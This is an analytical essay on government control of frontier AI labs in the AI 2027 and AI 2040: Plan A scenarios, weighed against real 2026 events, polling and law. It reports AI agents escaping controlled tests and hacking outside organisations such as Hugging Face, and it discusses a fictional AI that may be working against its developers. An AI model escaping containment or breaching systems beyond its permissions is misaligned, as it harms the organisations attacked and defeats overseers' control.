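The government gains control in small steps, and most of them respond to something that has just happened in the story.

| Date | What the government does | Reason in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | None stated |
| February 2027 | Rejects nationalisation and adds security requirements to the contract | Advisers warn that nationalisation would ruin a productive company |
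| February 2027 | Adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team | China has stolen Agent-2 |
| May 2027 | Requires security clearances within two months | Employees can pass on algorithmic secrets by word of mouth |
| August 2027 | Wiretaps employees and plans for using the Defense Production Act (DPA) | AI now dominates AI research, and officials fear losing to China |
| October 2027 | Sets up the Oversight Committee | Officials fear a misaligned AI, an overpowerful company and job losses |
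| October 2027 | Drops its plan to replace the chief executive | Employees protest |

Until October, officials mostly want to keep OpenBrain's technology away from China. They can pursue that with contract terms, guards and wiretaps, so owning the company would add little. OpenBrain also cooperates. It voluntarily shows Agent-2 to the government, partly because the White House can cut red tape, help with security and perhaps slow down competitors, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote. The government gets most of what it asks for, so it has little reason to nationalise the company. This is probably the best explanation for the partial takeover, although nobody in the story offers it.

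The president hears a weaker argument. His advisers, who are leaders of the technology industry, tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". This choice of advisers is realistic, since Donald Trump's AI adviser when the scenario came out was the venture capitalist David Sacks. They presumably mean that the best researchers would quit or do worse work under the state. That makes sense in February, when Agent-2 only triples the pace of algorithmic progress and OpenBrain still depends on its staff. By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and by September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do the research. Losing staff would then matter much less, yet nobody proposes nationalising OpenBrain again before the branch point.

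The failed attempt to replace the chief executive has a similar problem. The precedent is OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. OpenBrain's employees have less leverage. In June 2027, losing all its human researchers would still halve the speed of OpenBrain's research, a serious setback with a rival so close behind, but the researchers matter less by October. Employees could still worry the White House in other ways, such as by leaking more memos.

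### The 6–4 vote

The Oversight Committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. Worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project depends on an AI that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and China is two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

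In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so only two of its ten members need to change sides. *AI 2027* attributes this result to public pressure and the members' own fears, but both are also present in the race ending. A close vote is a reasonable place to split the story, because the authors thought either result was possible. But splitting it there means that nothing earlier in the story explains why the committee chooses one course over the other.

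The story also doesn't specify how many of the ten members are officials. Six officials could stop OpenBrain without any other votes, but four would lose to a united company. "Partial control" could therefore mean anything from full control to a minority vote.

The committee's burden of proof may matter as much as its membership. OpenBrain stops only if a majority finds the evidence of danger strong enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) instead proposes that developers in a government project should have to show that a system is safe before moving to the next stage. It also proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Under those rules, inconclusive evidence about Agent-4 would be a reason to stop. However, a board that feared losing to China could still accept a weak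 safety case.

### China's faster centralisation

China's leadership takes much fuller control than the US government does in *AI 2027*, and does so more than a year earlier. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, but in mid-2026 hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can't ignore the race to AGI. He then begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas and later share trained models, and over about a year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company. The collective starts with almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a secure zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

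AI 2027 argues quite well that China has more incentive than the United States to pool its companies' computing power. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, divided among several companies, while OpenBrain alone has about 20 percent by 2027. No Chinese company can compete with OpenBrain unless the others give up their chips, whereas the United States already has a company that can win on its own. Even after pooling its resources, China advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, mostly because it still has fewer chips.

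The lack of resistance is harder to believe. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention resistance only in a footnote, about companies that don't want to contribute all their computing power. The Chinese state can overrule powerful businesses, as it did in November 2020 when regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a finance company, days before trading began. But that took one order, while a merger requires rival founders and researchers to share their best ideas for months. No such merger had become public by autumn 2026, although companies could start sharing ideas without announcing it.

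### How the slowdown ending consolidates computing power

The American government comes closer to China's approach in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain spends October 2027 training a safer but weaker AI, and DeepCent catches up. To protect the American lead, the president negotiates with the other AI companies, whose leaders agree to what *AI 2027* calls "soft nationalization". He then uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

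This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times what DeepCent has. The United States as a whole has about 70 percent, but the remaining 20 percentage points are in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

The rival chief executives agree because they want to keep some power and don't trust OpenBrain with safety. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged project. A new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's governing principles, and every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI. The executives and officials still share control, but now because they each fear that someone will use superintelligence to seize power.

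In a footnote, AI 2027 says the executives make the merger "politically and legally possible" by not suing and by accepting token payments for their computing power. The scenario puts the cost of owning all the world's active AI computing power at $1 trillion in late 2026, so the 30 percent that OpenBrain gains would have cost about $300 billion then, and probably more a year later.

Most of that money belongs to shareholders, whom the footnote doesn't mention. A chief executive can trade his company's data centres for a seat on a committee, but the shareholders get neither the seat nor a fair price. They could sue the directors or demand compensation from the government under the Fifth Amendment. The DPA partly protects the directors by shielding companies from liability for obeying orders issued under it. A claim against the government would probably take years, so it might raise the price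 without stopping the transfer in November 2027. The executives' cooperation could therefore be enough for a quick merger, though the merger would probably still be expensive.

Partial control is also more workable in AI 2027 because OpenBrain's rivals are well behind. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes this assumption because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Two competitors enter 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. The chief executive of a company that might take the lead by the end of the year has much less reason to give up its data centres, and a committee that controls only OpenBrain would leave two nearly equal companies free to continue.

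### What the law allows

In the main story, the government's authority over OpenBrain begins with a contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose an "other transaction", a flexible agreement in which the Pentagon and the company negotiate nearly all the terms. An ordinary defence contract usually lets the government order some changes without the company's consent, but an "other transaction" gives it that power only if the company agreed to include it in the terms.

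OpenBrain would therefore probably have to consent to the amendment that creates the Oversight Committee. The Pentagon's money is unlikely to persuade a company with annual revenue of $35 billion. The government's leverage would instead come from what else it could do to OpenBrain, including no longer protecting it from competitors and regulators.

The DPA could also help OpenBrain from 2026, long before anyone proposes to take its rivals' data centres. The footnote gives OpenBrain's contract a "DX" rating, the highest in a priority system based on the DPA. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so the rating could move OpenBrain ahead of its rivals in the queue for chips.

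Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. She thinks that, read literally, it might let the government effectively ban frontier training outside a government project by claiming all the computing power such training needs. But she notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

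One dispute is whether the Defense Production Act lets the government take ownership of a data centre or only direct its use. The original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president today might be able to make a cloud company serve OpenBrain before its other customers. The legal basis is much weaker for the White House's August plan to take rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. Selling the rivals' computing power, as in the slowdown ending, is easier to defend.

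The main precedent against a seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike would have cut the steel supply for the Korean War. Congress had provided legal ways to seize property, including one in the DPA, but the government considered the DPA's procedure too cumbersome. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

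Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case became the standard guide to presidential power. He wrote that the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when it has been silent. A president who took data centres under the DPA would claim that Congress had authorised him to do so. If the courts decided that the act didn't cover the seizure, he would be in roughly the same position as Truman, whose order the Supreme Court struck down even though the country was at war.

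The case also undermines Kokotajlo and Lifland's claim that the courts are too slow to stop OpenBrain. A district judge blocked Truman's seizure three weeks after his order, and the Supreme Court ruled after 55 days. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about 60 days after the leak. But the steel case moved quickly because the owners sued at once over a visible seizure. OpenBrain signs its contract willingly, and the rival executives in the slowdown ending promise not to sue, so a judge might have no case to decide. Courts also often defer to presidents on national security, as Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in the same footnote.

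### What Washington did in 2025 and 2026

The scenario was right about the first step, but the step happened earlier than predicted. In June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* appeared, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. It was an "other transaction," the type of contract that Kokotajlo and Lifland had chosen for the scenario without much confidence.

The Pentagon and Anthropic then had a dispute that has no equivalent in the story. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for all lawful uses and threatened to invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply chain risk. He chose the second option, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily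 blocked these measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand while the case continued.

Officials in *AI 2027* also turn to the DPA, but 18 months after the real threat and for a different purpose. They want to take computing power from weaker companies and give it to the leader, whereas the real threat was meant to make a leading company drop its limits on military use of its product. It is doubtful that the DPA allows the government to force such a change, since ordering a company to supply a product is different from ordering it to change the conditions of use.

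In the scenario, officials tighten their control partly because they fear that OpenBrain's AI is unsafe, and the company is eager to please them. In its dispute with the government, Anthropic wanted more restrictions than the government did, so more government control would not necessarily have meant more caution.

The other surprise was government ownership of company shares. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in 2025 the government bought about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. Officials later held early talks about similar stakes in AI companies, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). The companies would hand over the shares voluntarily, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households. Altman first raised the idea with Trump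 in 2025.

By July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Anthropic hadn't discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). When *TIME* later asked Trump about taking stakes in the two companies, he answered, "I might." Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, points out that no legal mechanism exists for such a plan. The government could convert Intel's chip factory subsidies into shares, but it had given the AI labs no comparable subsidies.

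Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares instead of cash (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that everyone should benefit from AI because it is built on humanity's collective knowledge. If Congress passed the bill, the president wouldn't need to rely on a broad reading of the Defense Production Act, though the companies would surely challenge the tax in court.

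The two plans differ greatly in scale. At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives for OpenAI, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $125 per American. The Sanders fund would be worth about $20,000 per American and would pay each more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). The fund would have to pay out roughly 5 percent of its value each year, from dividends or by selling shares.

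*Code Isn't a Coup*, from the newsletter robotwave, is too generous in crediting *AI 2027* with predicting the nationalisation of frontier labs more than a year before these proposals. In the main story of *AI 2027*, the president rejects nationalisation, and the "soft" version happens only in the ending its authors thought less likely. Before the branch point, nobody suggests that the government should buy or receive shares in OpenBrain.

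The Oversight Committee gives the government control without ownership, unlike a passive stake such as the one in Intel. The closest real match to the committee is the "golden share" that the Trump administration obtained when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. It lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, although the government owns none of the company's ordinary stock. This shows that an American government can negotiate a veto over a private company, but the administration had unusual leverage because a foreign buyer needed its permission. It wouldn't have that leverage over OpenBrain, an American company that isn't for sale.

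Government shares in an AI company could also make a president less willing to slow AI. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that CoinGape reports OpenAI was seeking in autumn 2026, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion. A pause that halved the company's value would cost the public $35 billion, and a president who had promised households a dividend would have to explain the loss. In *AI 2027* the government has no OpenBrain shares when the committee votes, but the committee still decides to continue in the ending the authors considered more likely.

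## Did the AI incidents of 2026 produce the backlash the scenarios expect?

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* the memo about Agent-4 in October 2027. The leak leads to public fury, subpoenas from Congress, European summits demanding a pause and, that same month, government seats on OpenBrain's committee. In the summer of 2026, real AI agents escaped from their tests and attacked outside organisations. These incidents are the closest test so far of the backlash the scenario expects from the leak, although the agents were much weaker than Agent-4.

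In the scenario, both public anger and officials' own fear lead to government control. White House officials are already nervous before the leak, because things that sound like science fiction keep happening. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Agent-4, whose independent research would have seemed incredible to the same officials a year earlier. Officials' fear and public anger peak in the same month, so readers can't tell from the story whether either alone would have been enough to bring about government control.

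### What happened, and who responded

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew about the hack at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches involving their systems, and another incident involved access to an Australian government portal.

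| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opens an investigation of OpenAI |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI development |
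| By 14 September | President Trump rejects guardrails for AI |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more of its training after further incidents |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord on AI safety |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies |
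| 4 October | Trump names Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force |
| Early December | The force gives leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors |

Some items on this list are not responses to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have caused it. The dialogue with China came out of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that also dealt with trade.

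OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work before any government had ordered them to. OpenAI announced its pause 33 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders keep using Agent-4 because they fear losing their lead. The real companies paused even though they also had close competitors. But their pauses were partial and OpenAI's first one was short, whereas OpenBrain's safety team wants to withdraw the company's best system until it knows what went wrong.

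Employees were part of the pressure, as they are in *AI 2027*. Some AI company staff wrote a letter, and in September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over his fear that AI could wipe out humanity. He is the closest real equivalent of the story's whistleblower, but he was warning about where AI was heading, while the memo in the story exposes a dangerous system the public had never heard of.

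### Public opinion before and after

The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which twice asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Between 19 and 23 March, 55 percent expected more harm, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). The figure was 53 percent in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

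Hostility to AI had already risen before the incidents. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports that the share expecting more harm grew by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, when there was no famous rogue AI. The increase stopped, or at least paused, in the summer of 2026, despite several such cases.

Sampling error could hide a small change. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between the two polls is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. On this measure, the results are consistent with a slight increase in hostility but not a massive one.

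Reuters and Ipsos asked a different question, whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The Straits Times reports that 39 percent answered "negative" in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the change would be about 4.2 points, and the increase may be noise. If the increase is real, September's events, including Amodei's call for a slowdown and the resignation at Anthropic, are a likelier cause than the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the August poll.

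Comparing mismatched polls can misleadingly suggest a larger effect. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, based on a poll from around 1 March, 52 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which is 21 points higher. But the 73 percent includes 35 percent who were only "somewhat concerned", an answer that Fox News didn't report as an option. Counting only the 38 percent who were "very concerned" turns the 21-point rise into a 14-point fall. Neither figure measures a change in opinion, because the two polls also asked different questions.

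None of these polls repeats a question about AI escaping human control, the fear the incidents should have affected most. The two repeated questions are about AI's effect on daily life and on society. A person could become more afraid of rogue agents and still give the same answer to both.

### Why opinion barely moved

Many Americans already believed what the incidents seemed to confirm. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reports a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 86 percent of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 72 percent wanted to slow its development. Three years later, 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The combined 77 percent is close to the 72 percent from 2023, although Quinnipiac offered four options. An event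 that confirms a warning can't persuade many more people when three-quarters of the public already agree with it.

This explanation works less well for the two questions that pollsters repeated. Only 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in September, and 39 percent said it was having a negative impact, so both figures could have risen a lot.

Lack of attention doesn't explain it either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Most people agreed with the warnings, but Gallup's monthly figures show that hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem in September.

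The type of danger may matter more. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports similar results from a poll on 16–18 September, in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others. An attack that nobody told the agents to carry out raises the less common fear. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* raises both, since it also mentions bioweapons.

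Fear of losing control of AI could still draw people into the backlash who are unmoved by other complaints. In the Fox News poll, 58 percent of Republicans were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control, a higher share than among voters as a whole. Yet Republicans otherwise view AI fairly favourably. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, from April, 53 percent of them had a favourable opinion of it, compared with 43 percent of all voters. A leak about a rogue AI might therefore produce the bipartisan hostility that OpenBrain's approval rating seems to imply.

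There was little sign of the expected backlash by October. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. No earlier result for that question is available, so the incidents may have changed some Republicans' views without closing the gap.

Demand for AI regulation was high both before and after the summer's incidents. Before them, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans, according to an Annenberg survey reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. In September, 86 percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The second question was about a specific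 and rather mild policy, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Congress

Congress moved more slowly than it does in *AI 2027*. A Republican, rather than a member of the opposition party, opened the Senate investigation of OpenAI almost two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as almost gone.

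The calendar partly explains Congress's slow response. The House was in recess until November, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cites Trump's opposition and the lack of consensus among legislators. A leak in October 2027 would come in a year without federal elections, when members would probably be in Washington and could respond faster.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identify three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's systems improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary's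 emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. If Congress passed the bill on the day of the leak in *AI 2027*, the delayed measures would begin in April 2029, more than a year after superintelligence arrives in that scenario.

These bills are evidence that the politics of AI changed after July, although the incidents were only one possible cause. The companies' own warnings, anger about data centres and the Democratic victory in November all came in the same few months.

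The Nvidia spy scandal drew a faster political response. Within about five weeks of the first report, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced two hearings. Hashim and colleagues expect subpoenas for Nvidia's board. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Huang's testimony made AI legislation seem more urgent that week, five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

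One reason for the difference is that the hearings came after the election. Congress also had an executive to question about what he knew of the scandal, while OpenAI published its own account of its agents' attack. Like the scandal, the leak in *AI 2027* is a newspaper exposé, so the story's quick subpoenas are more believable than the slow response to OpenAI would suggest.

Legislators may also turn their attention back to the AI companies. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats and outside groups have listed the companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for oversight. If an investigation found that a company had concealed an incident, events would resemble the story much more closely.

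### The White House

The real White House responded less forcefully than the fictional one. Trump first rejected guardrails, then signed the voluntary accord 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, but nobody in government got a vote on what the companies build.

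Trump could resist without much political risk. In an October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, but few thought either party was better on the issue. According to AP, he believes the industry is vital to competition with other countries and drives the stock market. The president in *AI 2027* has the same two reasons to protect OpenBrain. That president changes course when fear inside the administration combines with a public outcry, and there was no such outcry in 2026.

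The accord came 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that executives rather than voters prompted the government, which would be closer to Aschenbrenner's account than to *AI 2027*. However, the accord is far weaker than the merged national project Aschenbrenner expects.

Government control may have grown since the signing. The Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline for hiring auditors, even though the promise was voluntary. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before the release of advanced models would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the government has something close to a veto over new products. That veto would not cover Agent-4, because OpenBrain never releases it.

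In the scenario, the White House plans to replace OpenBrain's chief executive but abandons the plan. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors to keep him. The scenario was right that a president might want a say in who runs such a company, but in this case the scandal led Trump to support the chief executive rather than seek his removal.

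### Other countries

In *AI 2027*, American allies are angry to discover that Washington has been showing them obsolete models while OpenBrain built something far more powerful. India, Israel, Russia and China join the Europeans in demanding a pause. The 2026 incidents involved no comparable deception of allies, and the companies disclosed most of the incidents themselves. Australia held a hearing after one incident involved its government portal, but the dispute was over that breach and did not include a demand for the United States to pause.

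China's response was friendlier than in *AI 2027*, where Chinese proposals for arms control get nowhere in August 2027. In reality, the two governments agreed to start talking about AI a year earlier and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The talks commit neither side to slowing down, but the channel would let them discuss an incident like the one in the story without first arranging a summit.

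### How much can these events test?

Almost every difference between the real incidents and the fictional leak should make the real response weaker. The fictional leak follows months of secrecy and a summer in which a cheap AI worker has disrupted office jobs. The agents of 2026 couldn't do most white-collar jobs, and AI's effect on the labour market was still uncertain, so fewer Americans had a personal grievance against it than in the story. The agents also attacked companies that many voters had never heard of, and Hugging Face and the AI developers disclosed the attacks themselves.

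This limits how far a reader should change her mind. Suppose she thought it 50 percent likely that a leak like the fictional one would bring state control within a month. She also thought that incidents as mild as those of 2026 had an 80 percent chance of not bringing state control if such a leak would bring it, and a 98 percent chance if it would not. Her probability should then fall to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.49), or about 45 percent. The numbers are invented, but any reader who thinks state control would require a much more shocking event will get a similarly small change.

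The incidents are stronger evidence against a looser version of the idea, in which each alarming disclosure makes the public more hostile until the government has to take over. Several disclosures came in one summer, along with warnings from company leaders, and the repeated polls moved by 3 points at most. People may even get used to such news. If AI agents break into a few more organisations in 2027, and each developer apologises and pauses for a fortnight, many readers might see a leaked memo that October as just another incident.

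## Where does AI 2040: Plan A find the political will for a slowdown?

The incidents of 2026 led only to investigations, a voluntary accord and some short pauses. *Plan A* requires an American president to stop a race that American companies are winning by 2029, and voters to accept that decision for eleven years. The scenario reaches this outcome in seven political steps, some better supported than others.

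| When | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Concentration of power becomes a political crisis | Argument that the danger is real |
| 2027 | Congress passes the AI Transparency Act | Stipulated, though similar laws exist |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election | Argument from the industry's growth |
| 2029 | The president chooses a deal with China | Stipulated |
| 2029 | China accepts | Argument from incentives |
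| By 2030 | Most other countries join | Argument from incentives |
| 2030s | Voters keep supporting the deal | Argument from rising incomes and better advice |

### From the Transparency Act to the deal

In AI 2040: Plan A, AI agents are already common at work in 2027, and people worry that a few executives and officials will end up controlling the most powerful systems. Congress responds with the AI Transparency Act, which makes AI companies report how they want their models to behave and limits how far their internal AI can get ahead of what the public can use.

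Congress's move is fairly easy to believe, since California and New York had passed transparency laws by the end of 2025. The limit on internal models goes further than those laws and would directly affect a company like OpenBrain, which has not released Agent-4. Kokotajlo expects companies to dislike having to open up their internal models, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. But he told Lawfare that the fictional act "doesn't really change the situation", because the companies are still racing.

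AI then becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. A reader of AI Futures Project's launch post quotes the scenario's line that both candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail". They have five main options:

- **Plan D:** race to superintelligence as fast as possible, which is the default.
- **Plan C:** slow down by a few months for safety while staying ahead of China.
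- **Plan B:** slow down, and also hold China back with export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A:** agree with China on a gradual advance that each country can verify.
- **Plan S:** shut down the development of more advanced AI.

The scenario leaves open who wins the presidential election. The winner carries out the plan he or she argued for, which newly elected presidents often fail to do.

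Kokotajlo expects AI to dominate the election because of the industry's growth. He told Lawfare that even if current trends slow, AI companies might spend more on data centres by 2028 than the United States spends on its military. He added that his team isn't confident in this step. The argument is incomplete, because an industry can become enormous without voters caring much about it. In 2026, AI companies were already spending huge sums, but hardly anyone in Gallup's poll named technology as the country's most important problem.

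The likely candidates weren't yet behaving as they do in the scenario. In August 2026, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found potential Democratic candidates reluctant to back a pause, while midterm candidates from both parties had been quicker to support a pause on data centres. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, warned that Vice President JD Vance could support a data-centre moratorium before most Democrats did. A campaign about data centres would still make AI a leading issue, but a candidate could win it by promising to keep them out of people's towns, without taking a position on a deal with China.

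AI 2040: Plan A stipulates that the president chooses Plan A. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". In Astral Codex Ten's account, several "Mythos moments", apparently named after Anthropic's Mythos models, convince officials that AI is getting out of control. Analysts insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes that both countries slow down.

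The United States and China stop developing new models for a time but keep running existing ones, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. They track down the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Other countries join in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

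Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one of his "possible regrets" is that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He thinks that serious domestic regulation would realistically come first, because Americans already want it whatever China does, and that it would make a deal easier to reach. China hawks argue the reverse, that the United States can't regulate until China agrees to do the same.

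His revised order is more believable because the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 were domestic, and the official dialogue with China committed neither side to slowing down. The revised order would also spread the political work over several smaller decisions, so less would depend on one exceptional president. However, each decision would have to get through Congress, which has been slow to pass any law on frontier AI.

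### What a recommendation has to show

Because AI 2040: Plan A is a recommendation and not a forecast, it has to show only that a president could choose Plan A, not that one is likely to. AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". That is a reasonable standard for advocates, since a proposal with a small chance of success can be worth promoting if the stakes are high and promoting it improves the odds.

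Plan A's authors individually gave it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in August 2026, said Kokotajlo had raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent after the attack on Hugging Face and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent.

Kokotajlo didn't explain those exact figures in the interview, but he called a related change "very encouraging". About 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. Until recently, he said, the companies had basically been planning to follow Plan D.

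Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained only three, so the remaining seven must have gone to other outcomes, such as a short unilateral slowdown. The summer's events apparently made Kokotajlo more confident that somebody would slow AI down, but only slightly more confident that the United States and China would do it together.

Friedman objects that a scenario doesn't really test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is partly right. The scenario can test what the deal would do once two governments had signed it, but it can't show that they would sign. A president deciding whether to spend years on the plan would need to know both.

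The lower standard, that events only need to be possible, also applies only up to the signing. AI Futures Project describes the effects of the plan as predictions, and opposition would be one effect of a deal this large. AI 2040: Plan A therefore needs to show that what happens after 2029 is likely, including how Americans vote.

### Consent in the 2030s

In AI 2040: Plan A, AI and robots do about 85 percent of all work by 2035, according to ITmedia. In the version that Rodriguez and Cox discuss with Kokotajlo, output roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. In 2026, nearly half of all Americans had a job, counting children and pensioners in the total population.

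The government keeps people content with a "citizen's dividend" funded by the income from AI and robots. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 per person per year when it starts in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. An economy that doubles every year would grow fourfold in those two years, but the dividend grows 64-fold because the government ties it to the supply of computing power.

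These numbers are hard to believe, but the political argument doesn't depend on them being right. If the dividend were a tenth as large, a family of four would still receive $640,000 a year, and most voters would probably tolerate a great deal of disruption for that.

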